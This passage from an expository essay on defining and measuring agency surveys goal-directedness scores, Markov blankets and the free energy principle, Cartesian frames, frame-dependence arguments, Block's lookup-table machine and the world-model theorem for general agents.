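If every utility function is allowed, the score can't be used to distinguish an agent's means from its ends. The icy mouse's choice affects its chance of cheese only through its position. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a case like this, the score for the intermediate variable is at least as high as the score for the final one. So the mouse looks at least as directed towards being in a particular square as towards cheese. They consider this an advantage, because an agent with plans for next week must already show some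 goal-directed behaviour tomorrow, so an observer needn't wait a week to detect it. The goal test from *Discovering Agents* was designed to determine which of the two variables an agent values for its own sake, by cutting the link between them.

### Computing the score

A system that makes many moves in a row has too many policies to examine one by one. When the system can see the current state of its environment, MacDermott and colleagues show that the predictors form a family controlled by a single number, β. For a single choice, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility. The policy is random if β is zero, nearly optimal if β is large and positive, and close to the worst possible if β is large and negative. For the mouse that chooses right with probability 0.8, β is about 1.39 when going right has utility 1 and the alternative has utility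 0.

For a known utility function, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Start from some value of β and compute its policy, working backwards from the last move to the first.
2. Compare the expected utility of that policy with what the real system achieves.
3. Raise β if the real system does better, and lower it if the real system does worse.

When the two are equal, β gives the best prediction. There is only one peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one.

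When the goal is unknown, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search can get stuck, so it returns only a lower bound on the true score. Both versions also need access to the environment to find out what other policies would achieve there, so recordings of the system alone are not enough.

### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30 per cent of moves, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. The scores below use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

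In one experiment, MEG fell, as it should, when random moves replaced a growing share of a good policy's moves. With 10 per cent of moves random, MEG was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the network could find. With half of them random, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90 per cent both were below 0.1.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 matters more than the decline. Optimal policies in the other experiment scored at least 16.8 for the reward they were pursuing, so a small share of random moves seems to remove most of the score. This is probably because the predictors assign a lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, while these agents were as likely to make a random move towards the cliff as a harmless one in the open. The score depends on the assumed pattern of errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect. An agent that pursues exactly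 the reward its designers gave it, but occasionally makes mistakes, can appear to pursue a different goal much more strongly.

The other experiment used only optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
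| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is trying to. That fits the drop from 37.8 to 16.8, but not the small rise at the end. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the actual reward does. The agent values all the goal squares equally and goes to those only because they are closest.

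The first row shows the limits of the search. The network could in principle have represented the actual reward, or something very close to it, so its best score should have been about 37.8 or higher, but it averaged 34.3. The experiments were also tiny and ran on a laptop, and MacDermott and colleagues say the calculation may be intractable for larger problems.

### What the score leaves open

Someone has to choose which variables the goal can be about. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so the clockwork toy counts as perfectly directed at going right. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the target variables, for example by using only the states of the environment. But on a dry floor, the mouse's position reveals which way it chose, and the toy still scores a full bit for being on the right. Leaving out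 actions therefore helps only when they can't be inferred from the states. MacDermott and colleagues also mention penalising complicated utility functions, but don't adopt this.

Choosing too few variables causes the opposite error. If a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system lacks goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong as a criticism of MEG, because the true score is the same for any two observers who agree on the variables and the class of utility functions. However, the method doesn't specify which variables to use.

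A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. A short-sighted mouse that tries as hard as it can may still choose the right side only 80 per cent of the time, which gives it the same score, 0.28 bits, as a sharp-eyed mouse that is often not hungry. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a system's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

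The last problem is that a system can score well by accident. Suppose the mouse and the clockwork toy both play a game in which the cheese is visible and is on the right nine times out of ten. The mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, wherever it is, and scores 0.28 bits. The toy always goes right, so it reaches the cheese 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.53 bits. By this measure, the toy pursues cheese nearly twice as strongly as the mouse. If the cheese is instead on each side equally often, the mouse still scores 0.28 bits, but the toy scores zero.

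Only the situations in which the toy was observed have changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early move takes them into different parts of their environment. They suggest measuring under interventions, but someone would have to decide which interventions to try. If an experimenter only moved the cheese between places on the right, the toy would still look better at hunting cheese.

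## Drawing the boundary, and whether agency depends on it

Before an observer can measure how strongly a mouse pursues cheese, she has to decide what counts as the mouse. Most tests for agency leave this decision to her. Orseau and colleagues compare descriptions of a system's inputs and outputs, which requires someone to have already separated the system from its environment. Kenton and colleagues' method can identify a variable as a decision only if the experimenter has included that variable in the graph. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) explicitly assumes the distinction between a system and its environment, and addresses how actions begin inside the system.

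A mouse's skin will usually serve as the boundary between it and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow a harder case from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. If she is using it to feel her way along a dark path, she senses and acts through it, so we might count it as part of her. If she is whittling it, it is just another object in her surroundings. The stick could be the same in both cases, so examining it wouldn't tell us where to draw the boundary.

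### Markov blankets

One proposal is to define the boundary statistically, using a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that screens one part of a model from the rest. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are graphs without loops whose arrows show how the probability of each variable depends on others. A variable's blanket is the smallest set of other variables whose values, once known, make the rest of the graph irrelevant to estimating that variable.

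Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in your house. Movement sets off the alarm, and so can a power surge. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone you if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The graph is:

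burglar → movement ← cat

movement → alarm ← power surge

alarm → Gloria phones

alarm → John phones ← tinnitus

In such a graph, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of "John phones" is the alarm and the tinnitus. If you know about both, learning whether a cat or a burglar set the alarm off doesn't change your estimate of whether John phones. The blanket of "movement" is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge belongs there even though it doesn't influence movement, because if the alarm has sounded, learning that there was a surge makes movement less likely.

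The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a more ambitious role. His free energy principle says that any self-organising system has to minimise a quantity called variational free energy if it is to keep up adaptive exchanges with its environment. In a simple case with discrete states, the quantity is

F = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x, y)]

Here y is what the system senses, x is a hidden state of the world, p(x, y) is the probability of the two occurring together, and q(x) is the system's current estimate of the hidden state. The sum runs over all hidden states.

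Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse smells it on the right. Smells come from the correct side 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse keeps its estimate at 50:50, its free energy is about 1.74 bits. If it becomes certain that the cheese is on the right, its free energy is about 1.15 bits. The minimum is 1 bit, which the mouse reaches when it gives the right-hand side a probability of 0.9, the value given by Bayes' rule. Minimising free energy is therefore a way of drawing inferences from the senses. A system can also act to bring what it senses closer to what it expects.

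This picture needs an inside that estimates and an outside for it to estimate. Researchers working on the free energy principle divide the states of the world into internal states, external states, and the states between them. Those between are sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. Together they form a Markov blanket, which researchers have used to mark the boundaries of living systems and even of minds.

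### Whether a statistical screen is a physical edge

The blanket around John's phone call consists of an alarm in someone else's house and a condition in John's ears. Nobody would consider these two things the boundary between John and his surroundings. The blanket also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a modeller could add the neighbours' phone batteries to the graph. The battery in John's phone would then join the blanket around his call, although nothing about John had changed.

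Bruineberg and colleagues argue that work on the free energy principle often confuses two things, which they call Pearl blankets and Friston blankets. A Pearl blanket is a tool for finding which variables matter to an estimate. A Friston blanket is supposed to be the real boundary between an agent and its environment. They argue that moving from the tool to the boundary requires further philosophical premises, and that the success of the mathematics can't establish those premises. They don't deny that real boundaries might screen the inside from the outside.

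*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that these are the same construct in two mathematical settings, one for static inference and the other for systems that change randomly over time. It adds that one can use the free energy principle as a modelling tool without taking its blankets to be real boundaries. The first reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because a blanket in a model of a changing system is still part of a model and not necessarily a real boundary. The second reply does remove it, but only by giving up the claim that blankets show where an agent ends.

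Other commentators on Bruineberg and colleagues disagree in similar ways. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from the tool, but see a continuum between the two readings. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that the criticism should go further, because Friston blankets don't do what supporters of the Free Energy Principle want them to do, even if one accepts them as a theoretical construct. *There is no "inference within a model"* argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether the mind extends beyond the head.

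The free energy principle has also drawn technical objections. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) criticizes its mathematics. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) focuses on the assumption that a blanket arises when internal and external states have no direct connection. This intuition came from graphs without loops, whereas an animal and its surroundings keep affecting each other.

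Even without a loop, a screen can fail over time. Suppose the cheese stays on one side for good, and the mouse gets a fresh whiff every second and remembers the previous one. The cheese can affect the memory only through the nose, but the memory still carries information about the cheese that the nose's present state does not, because two whiffs from the right are stronger evidence than one. As with the two-state machine, the second whiff raises the probability that the cheese is there from 0.9 to about 0.988. Including the nose's past states would repair the screen, but a blanket that extends into the past is less like a skin.

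Having a blanket also doesn't distinguish agents from other things, since every variable in the alarm graph has one, including the power surge. At most, a blanket shows where an agent would end if there were one inside.

### Looking for agents inside a process

A boundary should also belong to the same thing from one moment to the next. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) finds that Friston's 2013 account of living organisms has a weakness on this point. A method that identifies structures at each instant must then match each structure to the one it continues from the previous step. This is usually easy, but when two similar structures collide, there may be no way to tell which of them emerged.

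Biehl starts with an entire small universe, modeled as a multivariate Markov chain, and asks whether it contains any agents. Such a chain is a collection of variables whose next values depend, possibly with some randomness, on their present values. Conway's Game of Life is an example. The same laws hold everywhere in such a universe, so an agent can't be a region where they don't apply. Biehl remarks that this is also true of our own universe, yet regions that contain humans tend to be much more dangerous than regions that don't.

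Following Barandiaran and colleagues, he takes agents to be entities that perceive, act and pursue goals. He looks for entities among patterns that extend through both space and time, such as certain cells being black at certain steps. A pattern can involve different cells at different steps, so it can follow a thing that moves. If the variables are the squares of a floor, no fixed set of them is a mouse walking across it, because the mouse leaves some squares and enters others.

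A pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Biehl's motivation is that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones, so finding one half of a mouse makes it far more likely that the other half is attached. To test a pattern, one splits it into parts and calculates

log₂ [P(whole pattern) / product of the probabilities of the parts]

The result is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. Biehl calls the lowest result across all possible ways of splitting the pattern "complete local integration".

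One of his examples has two cells, which are independent of each other and never change. A fair coin flip for each cell decides at the start whether it is black or white. The results for three patterns are as follows.

| Pattern | Probability | Lowest result | Entity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 is black at steps 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Cells 1 and 2 are both black at step 1 | 1/4 | 0 bits | No |
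| Cells 1 and 2 are both black at steps 1, 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 0 bits | No |

The last pattern shows why we have to try every split. Cutting it into its three time steps gives 4 bits, because each step predicts the others. Cutting it into its two cells gives zero. Neither cell carries any information about the other, so the pattern is two separate things side by side.

Once someone has specified the universe and its variables, this method finds boundaries without an observer's help, but it finds a great many. Cell 1 being black at steps 1 and 3 also scores 1 bit, so a pattern with a gap in the middle is an entity too, and it overlaps with the longer one. Searching all the patterns and splits is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

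Being an entity isn't enough for agency either, since Biehl accepts that soap bubbles are entities. His definitions of perception and action apply to any chosen set of entities, and they generalise those used for the standard loop in which an agent senses its environment and acts on it. He doesn't define goal-directed behaviour, but he thinks we need to identify entities first, because such behaviour takes time and we can only see it if we know which perceptions and actions belong to the same thing.

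### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's approach doesn't look for a privileged boundary. It provides a way to compare the results of drawing the line in different places. A Cartesian frame has three ingredients: a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each combination. For small sets, one can write the frame as a table. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, gives this example:

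| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in the rain | umbrella in the sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in the rain | no umbrella in the sun |

The agent picks a row and the environment picks a column. The agent can ensure something if at least one row contains only worlds where it holds, and can prevent it if at least one row contains no worlds where it holds. This agent can ensure that it has an umbrella, and can also prevent it, so Garrabrant says that the agent controls whether it has one. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain. It can prevent getting caught in the rain without an umbrella by taking one, but it can't ensure that it gets caught, because the sun might shine.

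If the agent can see the weather first, the table gains two rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny". The agent can now ensure that it has an umbrella exactly when it rains. Garrabrant then adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the agent can ensure only things that are true in that world and prevent only things that are false in it. Controlling something requires being able both to ensure it and to prevent it, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure that it carries an umbrella if no meteor strikes.

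The line between agent and environment can also move. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, describe a corporation as one agent that contains others, such as its sales department. Suppose a firm's sales department sets a high or low price, its production department sets a high or low output, and the market is strong or weak. The table for the whole firm has four rows and two columns. If we move production into the environment, we get a table for the sales department with two rows and four columns. Both tables contain the same eight worlds, but the firm can ensure a high price together with a low output, whereas the sales department can ensure only the price. Garrabrant and colleagues call moving part of an agent into its environment "externalising" and the reverse "internalising". One could treat Bohr's stick in the same way.

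One could also swap the rows and columns to get a valid frame in which the weather is the agent and can ensure rain. The rows don't have to be actions, either. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes them as ways the agent can choose to be, so one could list a rock's possible sizes as rows and say that the rock can ensure that a pipe is blocked. Using the framework means assuming that the agent chooses freely among its rows, and nothing in it represents what the agent wants or will do. So one can use it to work out precisely what follows from drawing a boundary, but not to find out which side has an agent on it.

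### The argument for frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that there is no agency apart from an observer's choices. They call the choices that someone has to make before judging a system a reference frame. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A system is an agent only if it has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal.
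2. Whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a prior choice.
3. The choice is arbitrary.
4. So whether a system is an agent depends on arbitrary choices.

The first premise adapts Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, and Abel and colleagues support the second one condition at a time.

- **Individuality.** Besides Bohr's stick, they discuss a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. One could include the whole network and its random number generator in the agent, or only the last few layers. Nan Jiang has shown that which policy is optimal can depend on where one draws this line.
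- **Source of action.** A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of the movement, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. But to locate a source in a causal model, one first has to choose the variables, as Kenton and colleagues themselves say of their method.
- **Goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Since a reward function of zero fits any behaviour, the observer needs some principle to separate meaningful goals from these.
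- **Adaptation.** As with a neural network whose weights are fixed, a policy can change its output with each input while the mapping itself stays the same. The observer has to decide what sort of change counts.

Abel and colleagues say their argument is purely philosophical. They don't define a reference frame mathematically or prove that agency depends on one, and they name both as tasks for future work.

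### From a necessary choice to an arbitrary one

The second premise seems right, but it doesn't support a conclusion about every system. Abel and colleagues claim that "nearly all" agents have several plausible boundaries, and that "many" systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers in some cases. To show that a person's agency depends on the frame, they would need a plausible frame in which she fails one of the conditions. To show the same for a rock, they would need a single plausible frame in which it meets all of them.

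Bohr's example doesn't provide either. The person is an agent with or without the stick, which only changes how far she can reach. People who disagree about the stick can still agree that she is an agent. Abel and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that choosing a boundary might just be choosing which system to talk about, but reply that their argument also rests on the other conditions.

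But some of those other choices seem to be about what a word means. Whether someone is tall depends on whether we compare her with her classmates or with professional basketball players, but her height is the same either way. Similarly, a fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, while the policy itself stays the same. Both facts hold in every frame, and the observer decides only which of them to call adaptation.

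The third premise is the weakest. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but their examples mostly show that a choice is necessary. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. We have to choose a frame to state her speed, but once we have chosen one, her speed in it is a matter of fact. Physicists can also convert speeds from one frame to another, and they know which quantities are the same in all frames. Abel and colleagues use the term "reference frame" but have not yet offered anything similar for agency.

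*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) accepts that agency is relative but denies that it is arbitrary. Under its definition, whether something is an agent depends on what counts as outside, which large-scale states count as objects, how far ahead one looks, and what is done to maintain the system. It treats these choices as part of specifying the level of description, and compares systems only under the same choices. This makes the comparisons fair but doesn't show that the choices were good, since one could compare two systems consistently at a level of description that suits neither.

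Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence altogether. They object that it makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system, so agency could not be objective. But a property that depends on a frame can still be objective. The train passenger's speed relative to the track is a relation between two things, and it is as objective as her height. The objection works only against the claim that frames are arbitrary.

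Kagan and colleagues also need their own frame. Their information-processing test depends on whether a system's past activity changes how it responds to inputs, so the investigator has to know which activity is the system's and which is an input. They acknowledge that the line between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another. If an engineer regularly reprograms a thermostat based on its past performance, the thermostat and the engineer together might meet their condition even though the thermostat alone does not.

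### Frames that predict better

If frames aren't all equally good, there has to be some way to rank them. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule for choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power, though they leave open whether such a rule would be defensible.

The rule easily excludes silly boundaries. Suppose an observer draws a line around the mouse's head and the leg of a nearby table. If she moves the cheese, the head turns and the table leg stays still. If she pushes the table, the head does nothing to put it back. She would make better predictions by dropping the table leg and including the rest of the mouse. Any other observer would too, so the advantage of the usual boundary doesn't come from her perspective.

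The rule can also explain why the stick is a hard case. It helps to treat the tip of a person's stick as the place where she touches the world when predicting where she will step on a dark path, but to treat the stick as an object in front of her when predicting where she will carve it next. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. Someone new to a stick may watch where the tip goes, while someone used to it puts the tip where she wants it. The best boundary has moved because she learned something, even though the observer's view hasn't changed.

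The best frame still depends on what one wants to predict. An economist who wants to know whether a price will rise can treat the firm as one agent, but a customer who wants to know who will answer the phone needs to consider the sales department. Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar point about choosing between Bayesian models. Adding the phone batteries to the alarm graph would make it more complicated without necessarily making it more accurate for its purpose. But once the purpose is settled, which model predicts best is a matter of fact, as it is with the intentional stance.

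Abel and colleagues would have a stronger case if they could find two frames for the same system and question that predict equally well but disagree about whether the system is an agent. The thermostat comes close, because its mechanical and goal descriptions are about equally simple and predict much the same behaviour as long as the heater works normally. If nothing else separates them, an observer can choose either. For a mouse, it is much harder to find a description without goals that does as well across many situations. Agency might therefore depend on the observer's choice for a thermostat but not for a mouse.

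## What an agent must contain inside

Most of the tests so far depend on what a system does, or would do if conditions changed. Two systems could pass all of them equally well and still work very differently inside, like the chess master and the lookup table that copies her. The causal theory of action rules out the table as an agent, while the calculation that compares agent and device descriptions would presumably classify it as one.

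### A machine that only retrieves answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. A large team first lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. Each time the person types again, the machine repeats the search using everything typed so far.

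The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. The processing needn't be like a human's, and Block would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology turned out to be quite unlike ours. He only rules out some ways of producing the behaviour, such as retrieving it from a list.

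Block's argument is about intelligence, but he extends it to behaviour of every kind. If a robot's senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs, it can receive only finitely many sequences of inputs in a given time, so a lookup table could in principle give it every behavioural capacity that a person has. Someone taking the intentional stance would predict the robot's behaviour as successfully as a person's. So if being predictable in this way is enough for having beliefs and desires, the robot has them. Anyone who finds that absurd has to add a condition about how the robot works internally.

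One could also deny that the machine behaves intelligently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the machine needs a fixed time limit, and that its judges must not compare their conversations, or they might notice that one table is producing them all. Block answers the complaint about time limits by saying that people have them too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

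In his main objection, McDermott imagines that scientists have a program that models a human mind. Programmers could then apply automatic rules that turn a program into an equivalent one, and could end up with Block's table without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program.

This shows that the table's replies need not come from human writers, but the conversion may not preserve everything that matters. To store what the program would say in every conversation, something has to do the program's reasoning in advance, and the finished table does no reasoning. That would make the original program, or the process of conversion, a better candidate for an agent than the table.

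### How large the table would have to be

Suppose a mouse gets 20 whiffs of cheese before it chooses a side, and each whiff comes from the left or the right. A table with one row for each possible sequence has 2^20, or 1,048,576, rows, which any laptop could store. With 100 whiffs, the table needs 2^100 rows, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A machine that filled in a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

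If the cheese stays in one place and all the whiffs are equally reliable, the mouse can do just as well without a table by tracking only how many more whiffs have come from the right than from the left. After 100 whiffs this number lies between −100 and 100, so eight bits of memory are enough. The mouse needs so little memory because it discards everything about the sequence that has no bearing on where the cheese is.

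Conversation allows far more possibilities. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents were saying what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim. This seems right, but the size of the table still matters for identifying agents. If a real system responds well after any of the 2^100 sequences, it almost certainly isn't using a full table. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot defend Turing's test of machine intelligence similarly, by saying that it only has to work in the actual world.

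A behaviourist could also add a resource limit to the definition, requiring a system to behave sensibly without using resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that this concedes his point, because a limit on resources is a condition on what happens inside. He adds that human minds may not avoid exponential growth either, and may only postpone it for long enough. Both points are fair, but the limit is a very weak condition, since it implies only that the system exploits some regularities in its surroundings, without specifying which.

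### The world-model theorem

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that any system competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. In the theorem, a "world model" is an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken, with a known limit on its error. Researchers also use the term for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

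The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and its probabilities never change,
- the system can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions,
- it sees the current state in full, and never acts at random,
- it accepts goals that consist of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", including goals that offer alternatives joined by "or", and
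- for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in it, and δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, the system must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem applies regardless of how the system was built or trained.

To prove the theorem, Richens and colleagues give a procedure that extracts the model from the system's policy alone. The icy floor can illustrate it, if we imagine a mouse that follows instructions. An experimenter who has never seen the ice gives the mouse a goal with two alternatives:

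- scratch the floor, then set off to the right from the middle square ten times, and end up on the right at most k times, or
- squeak, then set off to the right from the middle square ten times, and end up on the right more than k times.

The mouse's first action shows which alternative it is aiming for. Suppose it chooses the right and has a probability of 0.75 of ending up there. Its chance of landing on the right more than seven times in ten is about 53 per cent, so it should squeak when k is 7. Its chance of landing there more than eight times is 24 per cent, so it should scratch when k is 8. The experimenter raises k from 0 and notes where a perfect mouse changes its answer. If it changes at 8, she can work out that the probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84. More attempts would narrow the range.

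An imperfect mouse may change its answer too early or too late, so the error depends on both competence and depth. If p is the true probability, the error is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt adds two steps and the opening signal adds one. When p is 0.75, the largest possible errors are:

| Attempts | Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
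|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A mouse that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 201 has the same guaranteed model accuracy as a perfect mouse at depth 21. So even a system that usually fails at long tasks must have a good model, as long as it succeeds at least that often. Rare events are an exception. If an event happens once in a thousand times, even a perfect system's model can be off by 0.003 at depth 201, three times the event's actual probability.

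Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that see only part of their environment and to systems that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. A system that acts partly at random must therefore still learn about its environment, although the randomness makes the extracted model less accurate.

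The theorem does not extend to short-sighted systems. If a mouse only ever pursues goals about its very next position, it needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. An experimenter who sees it go right can infer that going right works at least as often as going left. But if the ice may affect the two directions differently, going right might work nearly every time or almost never. Richens and colleagues prove this in general by constructing a short-sighted policy that is optimal whatever the probability is. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a world model in a thermostat, or in a bacterium that only responds to the latest change in sugar.

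### What "contains a model" means

The theorem shows that a system's policy contains enough information to reconstruct how the environment behaves. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show whether the system uses a model to plan, or what the system knows.

A lookup table can therefore satisfy the theorem. The experimenter's procedure depends only on how a system would act, so it gives the same result for a table as for a mouse with the same policy. The table needs only ten rows for the ten questions about the ice, with k running from 0 to 9. The first eight rows contain "squeak" and the last two contain "scratch". A few more rows can send the mouse back to the middle and then to the right. The table doesn't calculate what would happen on the ice, but the row where the answer changes records how slippery the ice is. A tide table contains information about the moon's orbit in a similar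 way.

A table covering every goal would be too large for a real system to store. With only two kinds of step, there are 32 sequences of five steps, and more than 4 billion goals that join one or more of them with "or". With ten steps, there are about 10^308 such goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. His own proof needs only a much smaller set, though that set also grows exponentially. A real system that handled all these goals would therefore have to compute its answers, and a predictive model is a good candidate for doing so. This conclusion comes from the size argument, and the theorem alone doesn't support it.

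The theorem is still much stronger than Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's older good regulator theorem. According to Richens and colleagues, the older theorem shows only that a controller's policy must be deterministic, given some strong assumptions, though people often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. A deterministic policy could be the same action in every state, so the clockwork toy that always moves right would count as a model of its surroundings.

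The new theorem also concerns the real environment, because Richens and colleagues require the system to succeed in the environment where it acts. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, a machine can have consistent beliefs about a coin that nobody is tossing. If Richens and colleagues required only that the system's actions make sense by its own model, the same procedure would recover that model, whether or not it was accurate.

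None of this shows that an agent must have a world model. The theorem applies to systems that can pursue many goals on request, and a mouse that only ever looks for cheese may not be one. Having a world model isn't enough to make something an agent either, since a weather simulation predicts a great deal without pursuing any goal.

### Three classes of information processing

The condition that Kagan and colleagues propose, that a system's past activity must change how it transforms inputs, applies to simpler systems too. To define it, they sort systems into three classes. In slightly simplified notation, with I for the input, R for the output and noise left out, these are:

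- Class I: R = αI. The system only scales its input, by a factor α that doesn't depend on the input, and has no memory.
- Class II: R = T(I). The system transforms its input by a rule T, which may use a memory of earlier inputs but never changes.
- Class III: R = T(I), and afterwards T is replaced by G(T, R). The output changes the rule that the system will apply to the next input.

Only systems in Class III meet the condition. Block's machine belongs in Class II because it uses the whole conversation so far but always searches the same way.

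To show how one could measure the difference, Kagan and colleagues simulate three devices: a simple thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before), and a memristor that also slowly adjusts its sensitivity in response to its own activity. They feed each device a regular wave and plot output against input. The switch produces two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor keeps tracing the same loop. The loop is a sign of memory because the same input gives different outputs at different times. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifts, which suggests that the rule linking input to output is itself changing.

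They also measure how strongly each device responds over short stretches of time while the wave speeds up from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second. The adaptive memristor becomes more sensitive, while the ordinary one settles to a constant response. This measure seems unreliable. A low-pass filter, which Kagan and colleagues put in Class II, follows a fixed rule, but its response would also change during the test because it passes slow waves better than fast ones. The drifting loop is better evidence because the input stays regular in that case.

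Their treatment of the thermostat also has problems. They place it in Class I, where one can recover the input from the output. But when a thermostat turns on the heat, one can infer only that the room is below 20 degrees, not how far below. The simulated switch also flips on a timer and ignores its input, unlike a thermostat. Elsewhere they list one kind of on/off thermostat in Class II, which seems to fit better. The thermostat fails the condition in either class, so their conclusion still holds.

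A deeper difficulty is that the distinction between Class II and Class III depends on what we count as the rule. The rule G never changes, so if we count T as part of the system's memory, a Class III system becomes a Class II system with a larger memory. Kagan and colleagues count recurrent neural networks as Class III, although a trained one usually keeps its weights fixed in use and changes only its internal state, much as the ordinary memristor does. The same choice arises with the policy of a fixed network that learns from its context.

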